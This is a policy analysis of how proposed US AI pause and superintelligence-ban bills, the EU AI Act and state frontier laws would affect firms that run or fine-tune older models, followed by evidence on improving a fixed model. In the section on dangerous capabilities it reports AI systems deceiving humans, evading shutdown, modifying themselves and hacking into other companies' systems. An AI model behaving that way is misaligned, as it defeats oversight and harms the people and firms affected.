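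Customers of closed models would lose many updates too. A claims desk that values predictable behavior might welcome that until someone found a serious fault that only more training could fix. The provider could still change the software around the model if "system" means only the model. If the word covers the whole product, connecting the model to a new database might also count as modification. The sponsors seem unlikely to want to stop a firm from rewriting its prompts. But people who recklessly violate some of the bill's provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, so a head of technology would probably want the question settled before approving such changes.

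The pause has no fixed end date. If it lasted six months, an insurer whose models lag the frontier by 18 months might see little effect beyond losing fine-tuning. But a new cabinet department could easily take longer than six months to hire staff and write rules. After the pause, companies that build advanced AI would need a federal charter, and each new advanced model would need federal approval before release.

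Casar tried to reassure people who already use AI, saying at the launch, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News. This seems a fair description of the pause. ChatGPT could stay online, but OpenAI could not improve the covered models behind it or replace them with unreleased ones, so users would stop getting the improvements they have come to expect.

### Clauses about dangerous capabilities

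Casar's assurance is less reliable for the permanent bans in the same bill. One bans superintelligence, which the sponsors redefined during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release at the launch three weeks later, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or has the capability to destroy humanity or take power from it.

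Under the September 3 wording, an AI system that matched people in a broad range of tasks would have counted as superintelligent. Amodei writes in his November essay that AI is surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another. If he is right, a regulator could have argued that some models already on sale met that definition. The later wording makes this harder to argue, though perhaps only for a short time.

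The bill also bans systems with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to HK01, the ban would apply to anyone who develops, deploys, owns or funds such a system. Ownership would be the main concern for a firm that keeps a model on its own machines, because a firm can own a system without training or releasing it.

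According to the sponsors, some existing systems have shown these characteristics. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, justifies the bill partly by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents were being tested, so it doesn't follow that the models the company sells would be covered. It is harder to argue that deception occurs only in testing. In his September essay, Amodei says that the models of 2023, unlike today's, were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive humans might cover most capable chatbots, including the one Casar promised to leave alone.

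He almost certainly does not intend that, and the department would have options short of a ban. According to the sponsors' summary, it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Tom's Guide says it could order a potentially dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. For the insurer, a compulsory modification would be much like any other change of model. Somebody would have to check the claims summaries again, even if the provider had removed a capability unrelated to insurance.

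The chances of any of this becoming law depend on the next Congress. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill had little chance of passing while Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats won both on November 3, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants a pause at the top of their agenda from the first day. President Trump has said he will not stifle the growth of AI, so he would presumably veto a pause. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors must reintroduce the bill and could change any of these definitions.

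### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed compute threshold would continue to cover old models and gradually come to cover cheap new ones too. If a developer's budget model takes 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train today and that figure doubles each year, its budget models would reach a 10^25 threshold in two years without ever having been near the frontier.

The House bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold annually. Raising it would exempt older models. Two annual doublings would take it to 4 × 10^25, just above Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and the insurer could fine-tune again. But the department could also have good reason to lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a threshold meant to catch a certain level of danger has to come down over time. Halving it once, to 5 × 10^24, would bring in Meta's 70-billion-parameter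 model as well. Whether a firm's older model would be exempt next year would depend on whether the department was more worried about the burden on ordinary users or about smaller models becoming dangerous.

S. 2938 makes the threshold harder to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but Congress Docket notes that Congress would have to approve it. This requirement protects firms from a sudden expansion of coverage, but it could also leave the 10^26 threshold in law long after it stops identifying frontier systems.

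A proposal could also tie the threshold to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the largest known training run. Older models would then normally drop out of coverage as bigger ones appeared. During a pause, though, no bigger ones would appear, so the threshold would not move, and a model just above it would stay covered until the pause ended.

Whether a proposal covers a distilled model can depend on which computation the regulator counts. Suppose a developer has Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the teacher, write a trillion tokens of text and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on it. Training the student takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, about 1/200 of the House bill's threshold. Running the teacher takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, which adds 8.1 × 10^23. The total is still less than a tenth of the threshold. If the regulator also counts the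 computation used to train the teacher, the total rises to about 3.9 × 10^25 and the bill would cover the student.

Counting the teacher model's training toward the student's total would cover a large share of the small models that firms buy, since many of them are derived from bigger ones. Leaving it out would let a developer pass a dangerous ability to a student model that no threshold could cover. Distillation would also remain legal during a pause, provided that the teacher was already trained and the student stayed below the threshold. A firm that depends on cheap new models would probably prefer to leave the teacher's training out.

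Capability tests deal with this better in principle, because they measure whether a model can help with a weapon, however it gained that ability. But somebody has to run the tests, and the result can depend on the tools and instructions the testers supply. An older model that failed at hacking when it came out might succeed two years later with a better harness. A developer planning a training run would rather have a compute threshold, because compute can be known in advance and doesn't depend on who measures it.

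Tests based on developer size are the simplest for an ordinary firm because it can tell at once that it is not a frontier laboratory. They work badly if a small company builds a dangerous system. For example, the FRONTIER Act's two conditions for a very large developer would not cover a laboratory with $1 billion in revenue and an exceptionally good training method, although the lower tiers or the emergency powers might still apply to it.

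### How wide the coverage should be

Supporters of wide coverage have a good reason to apply a pause to existing models. If a law stopped only the training of new models, a laboratory could take a released one, run reinforcement learning on it for six months and call the result an update. Sanders and Casar's phrase about systems that can "easily be modified" addresses a similar loophole in limits based on capability. Without it, a developer could keep a system just short of superintelligence and leave the last step to someone else.

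They also doubt that companies will restrain themselves. Sanders's office points to earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if the technology got ahead of their safeguards, and says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. This is too strong, because OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August, though the pause was short and OpenAI chose when to start and end it. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that no other industry works on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

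A model's age is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sanders's office says that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, and a model that can help with such work today will still be able to in 2030, when it will be several generations old. If its weights are open, nobody will be able to recall it. A law that exempted every older model would exempt that one. This is a strong argument for covering some older models because of their particular capabilities, but not for covering Meta's 2024 model merely because training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

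Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was speaking for himself. Their published statements are about the danger of building superintelligence. Someone could agree with them and still think an insurer should be free to fine-tune a model from 2024.

The best-known objection came on September 3, the day the sponsors announced the bill and almost three weeks before they introduced it. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, published a statement by its president, Daniel Castro. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for American families, that the worst risks are still speculative, and that China would carry on regardless. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.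 He objects to halting advanced AI, so moving the line from 10^25 to 10^26 would do little to satisfy him. His argument is relevant to firms with older models because they would eventually have received some of those benefits, but he says little about what happens to them in the meantime.

Others want rules for fewer companies. Amuse on X quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI as saying that a federal framework should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems. That group includes OpenAI, so it is asking for rules that would bind it. Amuse on X suggests that such rules would help the leading companies anyway. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer and wait out a delay, while a laboratory of 12 engineers may run out of money waiting. This matters somewhat to the insurer, because a small laboratory might sell it a cheaper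 model. The bill's tiers reduce the problem by requiring only very large developers to hire the licensed organisations, but an emergency order could still stop a smaller developer's work.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, takes a middle position. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that getting this right requires "a more measured approach". He has separately called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China.

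For a firm that runs an older model, the most direct harm from any of these proposals is losing the ability to fine-tune it. Lawmakers could probably reduce that harm without giving up the pause by exempting modifications that use less than, say, a thousandth of the computation that went into the original model. This would easily allow the insurer's fine-tuning on 100 million tokens but not a laboratory's six months of reinforcement learning. However, small changes can have large effects, and someone who wanted to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model might need no more computation than the insurer does.

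Lawmakers could instead allow fine-tuning only through a provider's own service, where the provider can inspect the training data and test the result. That would suit an insurer that uses a closed model. But the firm that downloaded its model to avoid depending on a supplier would have to use one again or leave its copy unchanged.

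## How laws already in force treat firms that use or modify models

Lawmakers who wanted to protect the insurer's fine-tuning could adopt the European Commission's test. The Commission normally treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a model developer only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. California, New York and Illinois have their own, closely similar definitions of a developer.

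A binding slowdown would probably reuse some of this wording. The House bill to ban superintelligence has the same 10^25 threshold as the EU's law, and S. 2938 has the same 10^26 threshold as the three states' laws. But legislators wrote these definitions for laws that mostly require documents, tests and reports, and the definitions may work badly for deciding who must stop.

### What the EU requires of model providers

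The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, on the "provider". The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Both of Meta's 2024 models easily exceed that figure. The insurer's fraud-scoring model does not qualify because it only produces a probability.

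Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. Providers of free, open-source models are usually exempt from the last two duties.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, have further duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

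Meta's 405-billion-parameter model exceeds both this threshold and the House bill's. A provider can argue in its notification that a model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. This could help the maker of a small new model trained on a lot of text, but it helps less with a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission and has since fallen behind. The guidelines describe later reassessments only for models that the Commission itself designated as risky.

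The Commission can also change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it because tens of models would soon pass 10^25. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

For distilled models, the guidelines count the computation used to generate private training text with the teacher model, but not the computation used to train the teacher. The 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would therefore stay well below the systemic-risk threshold.

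### The August 2027 deadline for older models

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, evaluate models and require a provider to recall one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests went to model providers, including more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

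Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed several other deadlines, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, still gives the 2027 date. These providers do not have to retrain their older models to remove data if that is impossible or the information is missing, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

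An insurer that uses a closed model from 2024 has nothing to file by the deadline, but its provider does. A provider with few European customers left on an old model might withdraw it from the EU instead of writing the documents, though the paperwork probably matters much less to that decision than the cost of running the model. A recall would be more serious for the insurer, which could lose its model without having broken any rule.

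### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses the one-third figure as an indicator of such a change. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

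If a firm fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, the one-third test becomes a simple comparison of how much text each round of training used. The number of parameters stays the same, so it cancels out of the usual formula for training compute:

modification ÷ original = new training tokens ÷ original training tokens

Meta trained its larger model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a firm would have to retrain it on more than 5.2 trillion to become the provider. The insurer's 100 million tokens of past claims are about 1/52,000 of that threshold. The Commission chose a relative test partly because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. A fixed limit would therefore have treated firms differently depending on the size of the model they modified.

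A firm that cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model uses a substitute limit. The limit is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The second figure can be far stricter than the normal limit, which is a third of the original model's training computation. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, the normal limit is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, while the substitute is about 3.3 × 10^22, or 63 times lower. A firm would still need to train the model further on about 79 billion tokens to reach the substitute limit.

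A firm that meets the test usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the firm takes on all the extra duties. These duties may apply even if the firm keeps the model in-house, because under the guidelines a model counts as on the market if a firm uses it internally for work that is essential to serving customers or that affects people's rights. A claims desk probably does such work.

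A firm can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU when it releases a model, a firm that builds the model into a system and puts that system into service in the EU takes on the provider's duties. The insurer therefore has good reason to read the licence before downloading a model.

### Duties that depend on how a firm uses AI

Other parts of the AI Act apply because of what a system does, regardless of its model's age. The Act lists recruitment and credit scoring, for example, as "high-risk" uses. The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), set both dates.

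These rules have no compute threshold. A statistical model from 2019 could be a high-risk system if the insurer used it to rank job applicants, but using the newest flagship model to tidy up meeting notes might bring no high-risk duties. Some firms that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

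The transition rules give firms a reason to keep old systems unchanged. A high-risk system already in use before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. Replacing the language model inside a recruitment tool might well count as a significant change. The tool's vendor could therefore decide to keep a 2025 model well past 2027, in which case a frontier slowdown would affect its customers very little.

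Some smaller duties already apply. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated since August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Firms that use AI must also help their staff learn about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A slowdown would leave all these duties in place.

### California, New York and Illinois

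California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as entities that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold. All three laws put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting safety incidents.

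| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Does fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
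| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed a separate test for distilled models, which helps firms that rely on small models. The article also notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can now push a model over the threshold even if its original training did not.

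Counting fine-tuning toward the total makes sense for a laboratory that keeps training its own model, but it is harder to apply to a customer. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* defines the total as including the original training run and any material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a laboratory publishes the weights of a model that took 2.4 × 10^26 operations, and the insurer fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, the total is still over 10^26, almost entirely because of the laboratory's work. It is unclear whether the insurer has then "trained" a frontier model.

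The legislators presumably did not mean to include such a firm, and an enforcer might well decide that such a small change is not material. But the state laws do not appear to have anything like the Commission's one-third test, so the insurer would have to rely on the enforcer's interpretation. The revenue test would not help a big insurer either. It counts the whole company's revenue, not just its AI revenue, so if a court did treat the insurer as a frontier developer, it would count as a large one.

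Few firms face this problem today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those will probably have open weights, and by 2030 many will be older models that ordinary firms want to adapt.

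### Three firms under the current rules

Three example firms do business in both the EU and the United States. The first sends claims to an older closed model through its provider's service. The second is the insurer that fine-tunes Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. The third is a software vendor that retrains the same model on 6 trillion tokens of insurance, legal and medical text and sells the result to insurers.

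| Firm | Computation it adds | Share of original training | EU model provider? | Frontier developer in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an older closed model | None | 0% | No | No |
| Fine-tunes lightly | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.0006% | No | No |
| Retrains heavily | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes | No, total is 5.2 × 10^25 |

The first firm has no duties under the rules for models, but it still has those that come with using AI, such as staff training in the EU. Its provider handles any requests about the model itself. Fine-tuning through the provider's service would probably not change this. The Commission would look at each case, but an important factor is who controls the weights, and the provider normally keeps them.

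The insurer that fine-tunes Meta's model is in nearly the same position, even though it holds the weights and has changed them. It should record how much computation it used, in case a regulator or customer asks. The vendor, by contrast, must notify the Commission in the EU, test its model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and document the 6 trillion tokens it added. It has no duties as a developer in the three states, because it would have to train on about 26 trillion tokens before the total computation passed 10^26 operations. Very few firms modify models on this scale. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might meet its test at that time, and that it had written the test mainly with future modifications in mind.

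### The same definitions in a pause

If a law used the EU definitions to stop providers from training or releasing new models above 10^25 FLOP, the first firm could keep sending claims to its old model. It might also keep getting updates, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The insurer could keep fine-tuning its Meta model, which the House bill would forbid. The vendor would have to stop retraining at 5.2 trillion tokens, or could perhaps do two rounds of 3 trillion each, since the guidelines have no explicit rule for adding up successive rounds.

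The weakness of such a pause would be in how it treats laboratories. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the one-third test applies only to outside firms. A provider's own further training never creates a new model. This is reasonable in a law about documentation, because the provider must keep its documents and risk assessments current anyway. In a pause, however, a laboratory could keep training a released model and call each result an update, which is the loophole that worries supporters of wide coverage.

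The state definitions would have almost the opposite effect. They count a laboratory's later training toward the 10^26 total, and Illinois also requires a new transparency report before a large developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model. A pause that used this wording could cover major updates as well as new models. All three firms in the table could carry on, including the vendor. But an insurer that had fine-tuned an open-weight model above 10^26 would have to stop if it lost a dispute that, under the current laws, is about whether it owes the state a report.

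Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by counting all of a laboratory's own training and applying the one-third test to everyone else. That would protect nearly every ordinary business that adapts a model. They might still want a fraction smaller than a third for the largest models. If an open-weight model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, a third is 8 × 10^25, about twice what Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter model from scratch. With that much computation, a well-funded company could make a model considerably more capable and still count as a user.

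## What a firm can still gain from a model that does not change

Even if a slowdown left the insurer with only its old model, the firm could get better results by changing the documents, tools and instructions it gives the model. In tests from 2026, some of these changes raised success rates by 40 percentage points or more, mostly on routine office work. They helped much less on tasks well beyond the model's original ability.

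### What lasts and what ages

A model's weights don't wear out, so if the insurer's model summarises repair estimates well today, it will still do so in 2028 if the estimates look much the same. Many abilities also carry over to newer material. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, on 8,950 clues from the quiz show Jeopardy! that aired after its training data ended. The model got 65% right, barely less than on earlier clues. Quiz clues are an easy test, though, because a clue written in 2025 usually asks about something much older.

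Facts that change are a bigger problem. Since January 2025, German tenants have been able to object to an eviction on grounds of hardship by email, whereas before they had to send a signed letter. A model trained before the change may give a tenant the wrong answer that an emailed objection is invalid. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on questions like this and found that they performed far worse when they had only their training to rely on.

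Knowledge of software ages in a similar way. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests models on successive versions of software libraries. Scores on the parts that change fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's training data ended, and by another 8.3 points across later versions. The decline starts before the data ends because few examples of a recent version exist when a developer collects the data. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 declined at almost the same rate, so a larger model starts with a higher score but doesn't age more slowly.

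The firm's own work changes too. The insurer may start covering electric scooters, or a chain of garages may redesign its estimates. The model can still do the old work as well as before, but the claims desk no longer needs that work done.

### Documents and tools

The usual remedy for a model's outdated knowledge is document retrieval, in which software searches files for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the model's instructions. When Prior and colleagues gave models the version of the law that applied on the date of the case, answers improved substantially on every type of question. Ordinary web search was less reliable, partly because it led models to apply the newest law to old cases.

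Retrieval matters most for facts that no public model could have learned. *ENTLORE* (2026) asked eight models questions about an organisation's internal documents. Without the documents, the models got almost nothing right. With BM25, a long-established way of ranking documents by keywords, they averaged 52.6%, against 36.0% for a basic form of retrieval. An insurer that has already connected its model to its files could still gain a lot from a better search method.

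Retrieving more documents eventually stops helping, especially with small models. When *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) raised the number of retrieved records from 50 to 100, the search found more of the relevant evidence, but one small model's accuracy fell from 25.0% to 22.2%. Retrieval may also add little when the model already has the general knowledge it needs. On biomedical questions, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found small and inconsistent gains, and some small models did worse with retrieved passages than without them. A 72-billion-parameter model without retrieval did better than every 7-billion-parameter model with retrieval.

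Tools let a model do more than read. The insurer's model could, for example, look up a customer's policy in a database or pass a sum to a calculator. *Orbit AI* (2026) compared tools with document retrieval alone in a small simulated workplace. On questions that needed several sources, tools raised a Gemini model's accuracy by 43.75 percentage points. The smaller Llama 3.2 gained much less. The workplace had only three documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages, so a real firm may not see a gain of the same size.

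### A better harness

Some of the largest gains come from fitting the whole harness to one task. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models seven business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and approving budgets. An automated optimiser read the logs of failed attempts and rewrote the harness without changing the models' weights. Results improved significantly in 16 of the 21 pairings of task and model. The average score of the best small model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, rose from 31% to 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, scored 90% with a generic harness, at about 24 times the cost.

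For budget approvals, the new harness gave Gemma a fixed plan and a shorter list of tools, and stopped it from sending the same message twice. Its score rose from 75% to 98%, slightly above Gemini's. Each search for a better harness cost $20, which the savings covered after 13 runs on average. The optimiser used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a cheaper substitute designed worse harnesses. A firm can therefore use a strong model briefly to design a better harness for a weak one that it runs every day, and could keep doing so with the strong models already on sale if frontier progress stopped.

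The weakest of the three small models still scored zero on two tasks. The gains were also smaller where cases varied more. When the researchers added more kinds of cases to two of the tasks, scores with the new harnesses fell from 89% to 68%. Routine car accident claims probably suit this approach better than disputed injury claims.

Other evidence suggests that the harness matters much less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular coding harnesses. Most of the differences between harnesses that they could measure precisely were within 5 points. On 45 hard programming tasks, the small model Qwen3.6-35B solved 10 to 15, depending on the harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many benchmarks, the spread between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

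These findings are compatible with the large gains on business tasks. Liu and Han compared finished general-purpose products, while the optimiser replaced a generic harness with one made for the job. A firm that already uses a good coding product will probably gain little by switching to another, but an insurer whose model has to choose among 40 tools when it needs seven might gain a great deal from a harness made for its work.

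A complex harness seems to help older models most on routine work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for fixing reported software faults in *Beyond the Model*. The OpenHands harness beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. For writing a whole program from scratch, however, only the newest models consistently did better with a complex harness.

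A harness can make a model succeed more often at tasks it already manages sometimes, or it can bring new tasks within reach. Repeated attempts help to tell these apart. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a better harness raises p, the chance of success on a single attempt, from 0.3 to 0.9. Even with the old harness, the model had a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If p is zero, more attempts will not help, and a better harness lets the model do something new only if it raises p from zero.

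Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Elicitation or Expansion?* and found that much of the gain was in reliability. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model by 16 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model solved 60% of the cases at least once and the smaller one solved 56%. On the hard questions in another test, none of the 40 harnesses from one search enabled a small model to outscore a larger one that used the original harness.

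There were exceptions where a model had lacked information, such as a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness never found the right document in 128 attempts, because its second search repeated the question. The new harness searched for the name the first search had returned, and the same model answered correctly 122 times.

### More computation and routing

A firm can also pay for more computation per answer, for instance by having the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with five low-cost models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, using a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison. On programming problems, they kept whichever of two attempts passed more of the published examples. This raised one model's score from 66% to 81% and lowered no model's score. On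 command-line tasks, extra computation helped none of the models they tried it on. Four of the five low-cost models solved none of the 30 tasks in a single attempt, while Opus solved 13.

Extra attempts can also cost more than using a better model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's mathematics score rose from 77% to 87% when it wrote three answers and then chose one, but the cost per problem rose from 5 cents to 18. Opus scored 95% at 10 cents per problem.

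Programming suits this method because a computer can check the attempts. No such check exists for a claims summary, so the insurer would need people or another model to choose between versions. Voting works for short answers, but only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right figure 40% of the time and one particular wrong figure 50% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost always pick the wrong one. Bay and Yearick conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that extra attempts soon stop being useful. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), longer attempts generally raised accuracy at first, but it then levelled off or fell, partly because the models lost answers they had got right earlier.

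A firm can also gain from routing, which means sending each task to the model in its set that handles it best. The same comparison with Opus gives a rough estimate of the gain. DeepSeek Flash solved 99 of 100 programming problems at 1.3 cents per problem, and Opus solved 93 at 2.8 cents. On 160 office tasks in simulated apps, Opus solved 148 at 9.7 cents per task, while Flash solved fewer than half. Sending everything to Opus would solve 241 of the 260 tasks for $18.32. Sending the programming to Flash would solve 247 for $16.82, which is 8% cheaper. The saving is small because most of the money is spent on tasks that need the stronger model. Once every task goes to the best model in the set, the firm can't gain any more from routing.

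### Fine-tuning

Where the law and the provider allow it, fine-tuning works well for narrow skills. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Without this training, models with 8 billion parameters were right only 20–30% of the time, on a measure that penalised favouring an idea because of its position. After training, small models matched or beat GPT-5.

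Fine-tuning is a poor way to keep facts up to date. When researchers trained twenty new facts into a model one after another, its accuracy on an unrelated benchmark fell from 81% to 62%, according to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026). The damaged model could still answer 77% of questions about those facts when the researchers put the facts in its instructions. The insurer would do better to fine-tune its model on the style of its summaries and retrieve the current policy wording from a file.

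### Meta's Muse agent

Meta launched its Muse personal agent in September 2026 on non-frontier models. Big Technology had expected it to fail, partly because a leading laboratory could build a rival on a better model. A few weeks later, the newsletter said the app worked quite well and credited standard models' growing ability to use harnesses that connect them to tools.

This is one journalist's judgment of a consumer app, made without a side-by-side test against an agent built on a frontier model. Muse had fewer than a million daily users despite heavy promotion, though privacy worries could explain that as much as the quality of the models. The journalist's judgment is also better evidence about lower-tier models than about old ones. Meta makes its own models and can put a newer one into Muse whenever it likes, which the insurer cannot do if its supplier stops releasing new models.

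### How much capacity goes unused

Most firms have done little of this work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of the business. But use of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, was below 10% in nearly every business function.

Figures on working time also suggest that firms could make more use of existing models. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a quarterly online survey representative of working-age American adults. Generative AI assisted with 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024. Workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of hours, or about 53 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone. AI couldn't assist with all of the remaining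 hours, since a language model can't do much for someone repairing a car.

OpenAI's customers provide a closer comparison, because they can use the same models. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares whole firms. In June 2026, the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as much text and code per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. Each week, 19% of active users at the top firms used saved sets of instructions called skills, compared with 3% at typical firms.

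OpenAI earns more when customers use more, and it acknowledges that volume is an imperfect measure of value. Agents produce far more text than chatbots do, so part of the gap reflects the kind of product a firm uses. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) studied more than 1,500 organisations with ChatGPT accounts and concluded that firms were still learning how to fit AI into their work. But that doesn't establish that the light users are missing out on profits. In *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's research found no significant link between use and revenue per employee. The revenue figures dated from before the firms adopted ChatGPT, so they could not have shown a benefit.

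### Whether a slowdown would help firms catch up

The National argues that a slowdown would be good for business because firms need time to connect models to their data, redesign jobs and train managers. It compares AI to electricity, which existed long before factories reorganised around electric motors.

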